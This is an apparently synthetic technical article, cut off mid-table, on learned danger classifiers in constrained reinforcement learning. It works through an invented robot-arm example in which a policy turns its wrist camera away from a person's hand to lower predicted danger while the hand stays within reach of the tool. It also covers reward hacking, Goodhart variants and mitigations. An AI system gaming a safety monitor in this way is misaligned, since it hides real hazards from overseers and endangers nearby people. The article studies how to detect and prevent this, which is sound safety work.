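# Danger Classifiers That Rely on Correlates, and Policies That Change the Correlate Instead of the Hazard

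## Learned danger classifiers in constrained control

A danger classifier is a learned model that predicts from observations, usually camera images, whether a state is unsafe. Engineers use such models to keep robots and simulated agents away from danger that no sensor measures directly. Because the model learns from examples, it may rely on features that merely accompany danger in those examples, such as how large an object looks, how dark the room is or how an arm is bent. An agent trained to keep the classifier's output low can then change those features without reducing the danger. This problem is related to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for its designers' goal but does poorly at the goal itself.

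### The constrained objective

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action an agent could take. After every action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. In the constrained setting it also receives a cost, a number that measures how unsafe the step was. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward, and the constrained version puts a limit on cost, the budget $d$. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated test environments, state the problem in its standard form, the constrained Markov decision process. With a single cost function it reads

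$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, the expectation averages over runs of policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later steps count for less.

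The cost may be an indicator (1 in an unsafe state, 0 elsewhere) or a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary; *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows both. With an indicator and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a total cost of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so a budget of 5 permits roughly one unsafe step in twenty. The budget limits the average over runs, so single runs can go well over it. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limiting the average total cost is one of the most popular ways to write a safety constraint, partly because the total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward. *SGPC* (2026) still uses it. Many training algorithms subtract the total cost, times a weight called the multiplier, from the total reward, and raise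 the multiplier while the measured cost exceeds the budget.

The algorithm receives a stream of numbers $c$, and whatever produces them determines what counts as safe during training, because the objective does not refer to harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the related criticism that constrained methods in general shift the difficulty from writing a good reward function to writing constraints and weights.

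### Why the cost is often learned

In a simulator, the cost is easy to compute because the program stores the position of every object. The environments of Ji and colleagues assign a cost when the agent enters a marked hazard area, touches a pillar or displaces a fragile vase. Outside a simulator, these positions may not be available. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The robot could not determine from its cameras where the sweets were inside the bag. Even with that information, it would have been extremely hard to write a formula for the failure states and a model of how the arm, soft bag, sweets and table interact, although a person can immediately see a spill in the camera image.

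*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out that a cost function for a self-driving car is hard to specify. It would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and all other unsafe behavior, while accounting for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. People also disagree about whether some of this behavior is unsafe. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) adds that designers may not know the right budget either.

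The usual answer is to have people label examples and to train a classifier on the labels. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings of the arm and the bag: 1,000 of random movement, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag cleanly and 150 in which it spilled the sweets. They marked the failures by hand. Their classifier $\ell$ takes $z$, a compressed description of the camera images, and outputs a score. Training minimises

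$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\,\delta-\ell(z)) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\,\delta+\ell(z)),$$

which pushes the score above $+\delta$ for safe examples and below $-\delta$ for unsafe ones. A negative score then means "failure". The loss rewards any feature of the images that separates the two piles, whether or not that feature has anything to do with spilling.

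Labels on single moments are expensive, so Chirra and colleagues ask for one label per segment of a run: unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. Their method then gives every state in the segment the segment's label and trains an ordinary two-class classifier. The best possible classifier under this scheme estimates the probability that a state is safe as

$$p(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

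where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are the frequencies of the state and action in safe and unsafe segments, and the learned cost is 1 wherever this falls below one half. A harmless state that tends to occur shortly before accidents therefore gets a cost of 1. The labels themselves let mere company with danger into the cost function.

In theory, the only harm this does is excess caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost never understates the true cost, so any policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state and that the classifier reaches the exact optimum in each. In practice they fit a neural network, which has to extrapolate from labelled states to unlabelled ones using whatever features the two share, and the guarantee does not cover that extrapolation.

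Low and Kumar go further and use one label per run, from which their model infers a safety score for each step. Labels can also come from a model instead of a person. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) prompts a model to compare robot images and pick the safer one under a constraint stated in words.

### Three places where a classifier acts

The first use is as the cost term in training. The classifier's prediction $\hat{c}$ replaces $c$ in the objective, and the policy must satisfy $J_{\hat{c}}(\pi)\le d$. Both methods just described, from Chirra and colleagues and from Low and Kumar, train policies this way. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same with a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One learned component predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight action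 steps, and its output becomes the cost. A second component, a learned reward model, predicts from an image whether the task has succeeded, and the policy is trained to raise its score. Much of the experimental evidence on manipulated classifiers comes from learned reward models, where the policy is trained to raise a success score instead of lowering a danger score.

A safety filter works at run time. It leaves the task policy alone until it predicts trouble, then substitutes its own action. Nakamura and colleagues build theirs on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the compressed description $z$ will change after an action. The filter computes a value

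$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\,[V(z')]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. Roughly, $V$ is the worst classifier score the robot will meet even if it behaves as safely as it can from now on. If $V$ after the proposed action stays above a small threshold, the robot carries the action out; if not, a fallback policy takes over. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, the unfiltered policy knocked over a neighbouring block in 36% of 50 runs and the filtered one in 20%. A baseline that used the same classifier as a constrained cost managed 28%, or 22% at a stricter threshold that left 70% of the runs unfinished. So a learned classifier can reduce real failures. Its assurance, as Nakamura and colleagues put it, covers failure only "in its representation of the world".

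*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the third use, in which the classifier blocks dangerous actions. A person watches an agent during early training, vetoes every catastrophic action and substitutes a safe one. The system records each state and proposed action, labelled as blocked or allowed. A classifier trained on these labels then replaces the person for the rest of training. The agent also receives a penalty for each blocked action. The scheme had mixed success on three Atari games.

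The three uses put different amounts of optimisation pressure on the classifier. The pressure is greatest when the classifier is a cost term, since every policy update favours behaviour that lowers its output. A blocker is under similar pressure while the agent keeps learning, because the penalties teach the agent which actions get through. With a filter, the task policy adds less pressure because it is already trained, but the fallback policy inside the filter is trained to maximise $V$, which depends entirely on the classifier's score.

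### Hazards, correlates and shortcuts

The hazard is the condition that causes harm, such as a hand within reach of a moving tool. A correlate is a feature that accompanies the hazard in the training data but can change while the hazard stays the same. The true cost indicates whether the hazard is present, and the predicted cost is the classifier's estimate of the true cost. A shortcut is a correlate that the classifier relies on because it predicts the labels well.

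*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules that fit the training data by how well they generalise. Some fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on those examples but fail when the source changes. The rule the designers intended is among those that work in both cases. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons using training images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common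 pneumonia was there.

Opportunities for shortcuts often arise from natural relationships. Cows often stand on grass, so a classifier can do well at identifying cows by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove these opportunities. A danger classifier's held-out test set usually comes from the same recordings as its training set, but training the policy leads to states outside those recordings, and shortcuts fail under this kind of change.

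In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that spurious features are difficult to define properly. They call such a feature "harmful" only if it triggers the classification on its own, as when image classifiers label an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird. In a danger classifier, that error would be a false alarm. Missing a real hazard is more serious, and a classifier can do so when the features that usually accompany the hazard are absent, just as an image classifier can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

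Causal confusion occurs when a learner treats a correlate of a label or outcome as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a human driver's recorded actions. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the masked network drives well on the road. Braking turns on a dashboard light, and the unmasked network has learned to brake when the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the correlation to a common cause, the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. Recordings alone do not show whether the light causes braking or braking causes the light,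 but an intervention does, because switching the light on by hand does not change the human driver's braking.

De Haan and colleagues also found the effect in experiments. When they added the previous action to a network's input in the video game Pong, its error on held-out recordings fell, but so did its score in actual play. Their networks copied actions and had no danger classifier or cost budget, so the finding that applies here is that accuracy on recordings can rise while reliance on the wrong feature gets worse. The brake-light example is easy to adapt, though. If a danger classifier were trained on the same dashboard images, in which the light is on at most of the dangerous moments, a policy could keep the light off and the predicted cost low by never braking, even with a pedestrian in the road.

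Three more invented illustrations show the kinds of correlate that a robot could change:

- Proximity cue: a classifier judges how close a person's hand is by its apparent size in the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. The arm turns so that the camera moves away from the hand while the tool stays within reach of it.
- Lighting cue: most recorded accidents happened on a dim evening shift, and the classifier associates darkness with danger. The robot drags its work, and the person's hand with it, under a bright lamp.
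- Pose cue: the arm was stretched out in most unsafe recordings. The policy learns to work with a bent elbow, and the blade reaches the same place as before.

### A test for correlate manipulation

Correlate manipulation is behaviour, intended or not, that lowers predicted cost by changing a correlate while the true cost stays the same or rises. To test for it, compare the policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$, for example the one that produced the classifier's training data:

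$$J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) < J_{\hat{c}}(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad J_c(\pi) \ge J_c(\pi_0).$$

The fall in predicted cost must also come from the change in the correlate. One can check this by restoring the correlate to its old value while holding the hazard fixed, and seeing whether the predicted cost goes back up.

The comparison with a reference policy follows Laidlaw and colleagues' similar definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the states that a base policy visits, and they say hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, with average speed as the proxy and total commuting time as the true measure. The optimised cars block the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows fast while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.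 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. This definition concerns rewards and requires the true outcome to get worse. For a safety constraint, an unchanged hazard is already a failure, because the predicted cost has fallen and the hazard has not.

The test requires measuring the true cost, but designers use a learned cost because they cannot readily measure the true one. Researchers therefore run the test in simulators or with an extra sensor that the policy does not have.

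Several other things can make predicted and true cost disagree, or make predicted cost fall:

| Case | Predicted cost | True cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate manipulation | Falls | Same or higher | A feature of the scene that the classifier relies on |
| Random classifier error | No steady change | No steady change | Nothing that the policy did |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Either way | Either way | The scene, to something unlike the training data |
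| Pixel-level adversarial perturbation | Falls | Same | Pixel values, too slightly for a person to notice |
| Tampering with a sensor | Falls | Same or higher | The camera or its signal |
| Real risk reduction | Falls | Falls | The hazard |

The categories in the table overlap. Random error stops being harmless once a policy trains against the classifier, because training favours states where the classifier happens to underestimate the danger. Unfamiliar inputs overlap heavily with manipulation. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that optimising a proxy tends to lead to states that the base policy almost never visited, where the correlation breaks down. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. The training data may also include brightly lit workshops and hands near blades, but not the two together. Geirhos and colleagues interpret adversarial perturbations as at least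 partly a consequence of shortcuts, because the invisible changes alter patterns that really do predict the label. A robot, however, can change the classifier's input only by acting on the world, not by editing single pixels.

Tampering is hard to separate from a change of viewpoint. In one of the test environments that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered. Standing there damages no sensor, but it changes only the robot's view of the plants. The wrist camera in the proximity example is a similar case.

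Real risk reduction can also be hard to separate from manipulation because many correlates have some influence on the hazard. Better light, for example, helps people keep their hands clear. A policy that cuts predicted cost from 10 to 2 and true cost from 10 to 9 does not meet a strict test for manipulation, because true cost fell slightly, but it still far exceeds a budget of 2. In such cases, the size of the gap between predicted and true cost is more informative than whether the policy counts as manipulation.

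Sometimes the observations contain the correlate but not the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a vehicle on a hot plate whose overheating became visible to an ordinary camera only after it drove off. While it was on the plate, no classifier could have determined its temperature from a single image. The safety policy trained on the camera's images kept the vehicle on the plate.

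## A worked example: how a constrained policy lowers predicted danger and keeps the hazard

The wrist-camera illustration becomes a complete example once it has numbers, all of which are invented here. An arm works beside a person, and the hazard is the person's hand being within reach of the moving tool. Engineers have labelled 1,000 training frames, of which 200 are hazardous. Each frame has two features:

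- $Z$ is the correlate. It equals 1 when the person looks large in the wrist camera, which happens in 190 of the 200 hazardous frames and 40 of the 800 safe ones.
- $X$ is a distance estimate from a sensor bolted to the bench. It equals 1 when the sensor places the hand within reach, and it is right in 90% of hazardous frames and 90% of safe ones. Among frames of one kind, its errors have nothing to do with $Z$.

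### The most accurate classifier

The Bayes classifier outputs, for each combination of features, the share of training frames with that combination that are hazardous. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) notes, no other classifier using the same features can be more accurate. Since $X$ and $Z$ are independent once the hazard is known, each adds its own term to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of hazard divided by the probability of safety:

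$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{200}{800} \pm \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \pm \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = -1.386 \pm 2.197 \pm 2.944.$$

The first term is the base rate, the second comes from $X$ and the third from $Z$. The sign is plus when the feature equals 1 and minus when it equals 0. *Complexity Matters* (2024), a study of how networks learn spurious features, derives the same weight for a model that sees only a shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $q$ of examples, the best output is $\pm\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Here $q$ is 0.95, which gives 2.944. The classifier puts more weight on the camera than on the distance because the camera predicted the label better in the training data.

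| $X$ | $Z$ | Hazardous frames | Safe frames | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 171 | 4 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 76 | 0.106 |
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 36 | 0.345 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 684 | 0.0015 |

With a cut-off at one half, the classifier labels a frame hazardous only when both features equal 1. It misses 29 hazardous frames and raises 4 false alarms, so it is right in 967 frames, or 96.7%. A classifier that uses $X$ alone is right in 90%, and one that uses $Z$ alone in 95%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the classifier that uses both features, and a held-out test set from the same recordings would support that choice.

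*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if in training it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. $Z$ already meets the first condition, and the policy makes it meet the second. In the training data, when the distance sensor places the hand within reach, 171 of 175 frames are hazardous if the person looks large, but only 9 of 85 are if the person looks small.

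### Three ways to do the job

Suppose the arm can work in three ways, and $X$ happens to read correctly in all of them. It can work close to the person with the camera facing their hand. It can work just as close with the camera turned away, which slows the job slightly. Or it can back off until the hand is out of reach, which slows the job much more. Constrained training scores each behaviour by its reward minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times its predicted cost. The last three columns give that score at three values of $\lambda$.

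| Behaviour | Reward | Predicted cost | True cost | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work close | 1.0 | 0.977 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.023 | −4.863 |
| Work close, camera turned away | 0.9 | 0.106 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| Back off | 0.4 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.391 |

The figure of 0.106 is correct for the training data, where a small image of the person together with a close distance reading came from a sensor error in 76 of 85 cases. Once the arm turns its camera, the same pair of readings means that the hand is within reach and out of view. The classifier still outputs 0.106, so the predicted danger is now too low by a factor of more than nine.

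Let the budget be an average predicted cost of 0.15 per step, which corresponds to a discounted total of 15 when $\gamma=0.99$. Always working close exceeds it. Always turning the camera away leaves 0.044 unused, so the best policy spends the remainder on the better-paid behaviour. If it works with the camera facing the hand in a share $p$ of steps, then

$$0.977\,p + 0.106\,(1-p) = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.051.$$

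The policy turns the camera away about 95% of the time and earns $0.9 + 0.1p \approx 0.905$. The hand is within reach of the tool at every step.

Such a mixture is normal in constrained problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that an optimal constrained policy needs to randomise in no more states than there are constraints. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves, for a problem about scheduling sensor transmissions, that the optimal policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, one that breaks the limit and one that meets it. In the worked example, both policies in the mixture are hazardous, and the limit distinguishes them only by their predicted cost.

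The policy also meets the test for correlate manipulation. The reference policy is the one that produced the training frames. Its true cost was 0.2 per step, and its average predicted cost was the same because the Bayes classifier matches the frequencies in those frames. The trained policy lowers the predicted cost to 0.15 but raises the true cost to 1. Turning the camera back towards the hand without moving the tool raises the predicted cost from 0.106 to 0.977, so the change in the correlate accounts for the fall in predicted cost.

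### Where the multiplier stops

Training does not solve for the mixture directly. It adjusts the multiplier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each batch of experience the usual update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J} - d)\},$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the average predicted cost in the batch, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a small step size.

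Two prices matter in the example. Working close and turning the camera away score equally when $1.0 - 0.977\lambda = 0.9 - 0.106\lambda$, and turning away and backing off score equally when $0.9 - 0.106\lambda = 0.4 - 0.0015\lambda$. Using the unrounded predicted costs,

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1.0-0.9}{0.9771-0.1059} \approx 0.115, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{0.9-0.4}{0.1059-0.0015} \approx 4.79.$$

The best behaviour is to work close when the multiplier is below 0.115, to turn the camera away when it is between 0.115 and 4.79, and to back off when it is above 4.79. The upper threshold is about 42 times the lower one, so an engineer who set the multiplier by hand could be wrong by a wide margin and still get a policy that turns the camera away.

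Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero. The policy works close to the hand with the camera facing it, its predicted cost is 0.827 over budget, and the multiplier passes 0.115 after 14 updates. The policy then turns the camera away, which brings its predicted cost to 0.044 under budget, so the multiplier starts to fall. When the multiplier drops below 0.115, the policy turns the camera back, and a single update raises the multiplier above 0.115 again. Each update with the camera facing the hand raises the multiplier about 19 times as much as an update with the camera turned away lowers it. The camera therefore faces the hand in about 1 update out of 20, which matches the 5% and 95% split of the best mixture. The multiplier never approaches 4.79 because the constraint, as measured, is satisfied at 0.115.

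Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of switching in a task without a danger classifier. An agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed pair of multipliers picks out the right policy, because every policy scores the same under one special pair, and under any other pair the highest-scoring policy is an extreme one, such as staying in one region all the time. Training therefore switched between extremes, and only the average over time met the requirements. They conclude that the policy at any given iteration of such training cannot, in general, be expected to be near the optimum. In the camera example, stopping at a random moment most likely yields a policy that always turns the camera away, and otherwise one that always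 works close.

They also observed that the policy responds to the multiplier with a delay. In one run the multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy switched only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn its behaviour. The multiplier overshoots during such a delay. In the example, overshooting 0.115 doesn't help unless the multiplier reaches 4.79.

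Much research on constrained training aims to reduce these swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier's exact best response is to jump from zero when cost is below budget to its maximum allowed value when cost is above. The paper's method replaces the jump with a smooth response. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the swings as a control problem and reports up to 74% fewer safety violations. Both methods make training follow its cost signal more closely. If that signal comes from the classifier in the example, the policy only keeps the camera turned more steadily. With a crude multiplier that jumped between 0 and 10, the policy would not turn the camera, provided that it adapted fully after each jump. The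 arm would alternate between working close and backing off, so it would be hazardous half the time. But its average predicted cost would be 0.49, more than three times the budget, and an engineer would count that as the worse result.

Some real systems update the multiplier using predicted cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for training models that respond to images and text, estimates expected cost from a moving average of its learned cost model's output. It trains a model's answers rather than a robot's movements, so it resembles the example only in how it updates the multiplier.

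### Tighter budgets and a less accurate classifier

An engineer who distrusts the classifier might tighten the budget $d$. This doesn't reduce the hazard at first, because the policy can meet any budget from 0.106 to 0.977 by mixing the two hazardous behaviours. Below 0.106, it has to back off in some steps. If it turns the camera away in a share $q$ of steps and backs off in the rest, then $q = (d-0.0015)/0.1044$. The table gives the results for two tighter budgets and for a classifier retrained on $X$ alone.

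| Classifier | Budget | Best policy | Reward | True hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Z$ | 0.15 | Camera away 95%, work close 5% | 0.905 | 100% |
| $X$ and $Z$ | 0.05 | Camera away 46%, back off 54% | 0.632 | 46% |
| $X$ and $Z$ | 0.01 | Camera away 8%, back off 92% | 0.441 | 8% |
| $X$ alone | 0.15 | Work close 18%, back off 82% | 0.511 | 18% |

Tightening the budget lowers the true hazard, but the hazard stays eight or nine times as high as the budget allows. To bring it down to 15%, the engineer would have to set the budget at about 0.017, and finding that figure requires knowing the true hazard of working with the camera turned away.

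Tightening the budget also takes time to have an effect. With a budget of 0.05 and the same step size, the multiplier passes 0.115 after 13 updates. The camera then turns away and the predicted cost is only 0.056 over budget, so the multiplier takes roughly 8,400 more updates to reach 4.79. The arm is hazardous at every step until then. Meanwhile, the problem looks nearly solved in the training log, because the predicted cost dropped sharply at the start and has stayed only slightly over budget since.

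Retraining on $X$ alone lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. The predicted cost becomes 0.692 when the sensor places the hand within reach and 0.027 when it does not. Turning the camera away now loses reward without changing the prediction, so the policy never does it. The policy works close about 18% of the time and backs off otherwise. The hazard slightly exceeds the 15% budget because the classifier predicts 0.692 where the true cost is 1, allowing for sensor errors that do not occur in the three behaviours. The retrained classifier makes three times as many errors on the recordings as the original (100 against 33), but it leads to less than a fifth of the hazard.

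Using $Z$ does no harm as long as the policy cannot change it separately from the hazard. If the camera were mounted so that it always faced the hand, the original classifier with a budget of 0.15 would give a policy that works close about 15% of the time and backs off otherwise, which is slightly better than the policy from the classifier that uses $X$ alone. Removing $Z$ from the classifier and removing the robot's control over $Z$ both work here, but the second keeps the accuracy that $Z$ adds.

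### Letting true cost set the multiplier

Suppose that an extra sensor, or a person reviewing the recordings, supplies the true cost of each batch. The simplest change is to use true cost in the multiplier's update while the policy still learns from predicted cost. With a budget of 0.15, the multiplier now keeps rising after the camera turns away, because the measured cost is still 1. With $\eta=0.01$, it reaches 4.79 after about 560 updates, and the policy starts to back the arm off. The multiplier then stays near that value, with the camera turned away 15% of the time and the arm backed off for the other 85%. The true hazard meets the budget, and the reward is 0.475. If true cost also entered the policy's own objective, the arm would have no reason to turn the camera and would earn slightly more, 0.49, with the same hazard.

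Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use this arrangement. Teams of agents learn mostly from episodes simulated by a learned model, which also predicts cost, while the cost of real episodes sets the multiplier. They prove that if the updates settle at a fixed point, the real constraint holds there, whatever the bias of the learned model. In 17 of 18 runs they checked, the model predicted less cost than the agents incurred, and the shortfall was about a third on both of the tasks they single out. In a simulated battle with eight soldiers on each side and a limit of zero losses, the agents lost an average of 2.05 soldiers when real cost set the multiplier and 2.49 when simulated cost did, and they won 95% of battles in both cases. That difference is weak evidence, because there were only three runs of each and the spread between runs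 was about 0.4. The multiplier ended clearly higher with real cost, at 0.54 against 0.22. Their learned cost is a regression on recorded costs, and they do not trace its errors to correlates. The study therefore supports the idea of measuring cost independently but does not test it against manipulation.

They also show where the idea fails, with a one-step counterexample. The safe action has reward 0 and true cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and true cost 1. The cost budget is 0. The unsafe event never occurred in the model's data, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy compares $0 - \lambda\cdot 0$ with $1 - \lambda\cdot 0$ and picks the unsafe action at every value of the multiplier $\lambda$. The measured violation raises $\lambda$ by one step size at each update, so $\lambda$ grows without limit, but the policy never changes.

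The camera example avoids this only because its classifier still ranks the behaviours in a usable order. It gives a predicted cost of 0.106 for turning the camera away and 0.0015 for backing off. The gap is much too small, but a high enough multiplier can make up for that. If the classifier used $Z$ alone, both behaviours would have the same predicted cost, 10/770 or 0.013, since the person looks small in both. Turning the camera away would then score better than backing off at any multiplier, and the measured cost would make the multiplier grow without limit while the arm stayed within reach of the hand. On the recordings, the classifier that uses $Z$ alone is more accurate than the one that uses $X$ alone.

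Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, combined the two kinds of signal. They kept the simulator's collision cost in the multiplier's update and added a danger score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description, such as one of a car about to crash. In a simulated racing task, the score did not rise before collisions and had a negligible effect on the multiplier, so a policy would have gained little by manipulating it.

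### The cheapest predicted safety

Both switching prices come from the same calculation. Starting from behaviour 0, a rising multiplier first makes the policy switch to the behaviour $a$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{r_0 - r_a}{\hat{c}_0 - \hat{c}_a},$$

the reward lost per unit of predicted cost removed. From working close, turning the camera away has a ratio of 0.115 and backing off has one of 0.615. Put the other way round, a unit of lost reward buys 8.7 units of predicted safety from the camera and 1.6 from backing off. The general rule is that the policy changes whichever feature buys the most predicted safety per unit of reward lost, and moves on to the next cheapest only if the budget requires it.

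True cost does not appear in the ratio, so a policy reduces the hazard first only if doing so loses the least reward for a given drop in predicted danger. In the example, turning the camera away loses 0.1 of reward. It would have to lose more than 0.536 before the policy backed off instead. Reducing a hazard often loses a lot of reward because the hazard is part of the work. The tool, for example, is near the hand because that is where the job is. The camera's angle, the lighting or the bend of an elbow often has little effect on how well the job gets done.

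The rule also explains why a more reliable correlate can lead to a worse policy. A correlate that predicts the label better in training gets a larger weight, so changing it removes more predicted danger. Suppose the person's apparent size agreed with the hazard in only 80% of hazardous frames and 80% of safe ones. The best classifier would be 92.8% accurate instead of 96.7%. The predicted danger of turning the camera away would be 0.36, well above the budget of 0.15, so the best policy would be hazardous about 41% of the time instead of always.

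Real reductions in cost follow the same rule but can be unwelcome for another reason. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing task, no policy completed even the first stage of the route, and lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled. Driving less does reduce collisions, so this is not correlate manipulation. Still, even an accurate low cost has to be read alongside progress on the task.

### What the example assumes

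The classifier in the example makes the best use of its two features, but real networks can rely more heavily on a correlate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compared trained networks with an optimal classifier and found that common vision models can be more sensitive to non-core features than those features' predictive value justifies. The bias was larger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and grew with depth. *Complexity Matters* gives one possible reason. Once a network has learned the shortcut, its learning of the core feature slows by a factor of $4q(1-q)$, which is 0.19 when $q=0.95$. If training stopped early, the network would then put too little weight on distance, and turning the camera away would lower the predicted danger below 0.106.

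The result depends more on the distance sensor being on the bench than on any of the exact numbers. If $X$ came from the wrist camera as well, turning the camera away could switch both features to 0. The predicted danger would then be 0.0015, the same as for backing off, and no multiplier could correct the policy. The assumption that $X$ is always accurate matters much less. With its usual 10% error rate, the best policy for a budget of 0.15 turns the camera away 93% of the time instead of 95% and is still always hazardous.

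The example also gives the policy only three behaviours and assumes it finds the best mixture of them. A real robot has to discover by trial and error that turning the camera away lowers predicted danger, and it may not do so in a short training run. Many training methods keep a policy close to its starting point, which would leave some weight on all three behaviours. Finally, the example keeps the classifier fixed, but retraining it on labelled frames taken with the camera turned away would raise the predicted danger of that behaviour.

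This example also leaves out random error in the predicted costs, which training can exploit too. If two actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.1 with equal chance, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.45. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated with actual long-run costs for two standard methods and found consistent underestimates in several simulated environments. Averaging many independent estimates shrinks that error, but it would not change the 0.106 in the camera example. Neither would a million more frames from the same recordings, because about 9 in every 85 frames with those readings would still be hazardous.

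## What causal and strategic theory says about manipulable features

In the camera example, turning the wrist changed the prediction and left the hand where it was. Four bodies of theory explain when changing a feature can have this effect. Most of this work is about people, institutions or reward functions, so each result needs some adapting before it applies to a danger classifier.

### Causal Goodhart: seeing a feature and setting it

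Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. In the extremal variant, it leads to unusual states where the old relationship between measure and goal fails. In the adversarial variant, an agent with other goals can exploit the measure. In the causal variant, someone intervenes to improve the measure, and the intervention breaks its link to the goal. This can happen even if the measure has no noise and the person correctly understood how the two were related before.

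The lighting cue is an example. Suppose that tired workers on the evening shift put their hands near the tool more often, and that the room is also darker in the evening. The shift is then a shared cause of the hazard and the darkness:

$$\text{hazard}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{evening shift}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{darkness}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{predicted cost}$$

In an invented example, the evening shift makes up 30% of working time. A hand is within reach of the tool in 40% of evening moments and 5% of daytime moments. The room is dark in 90% of evening moments and 10% of daytime moments. For the recordings, a classifier whose only input is the light level correctly predicts a 32.8% chance of hazard in the dark and 6.6% in the light.

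| Situation | Predicted hazard | True hazard |
|---|---|---|
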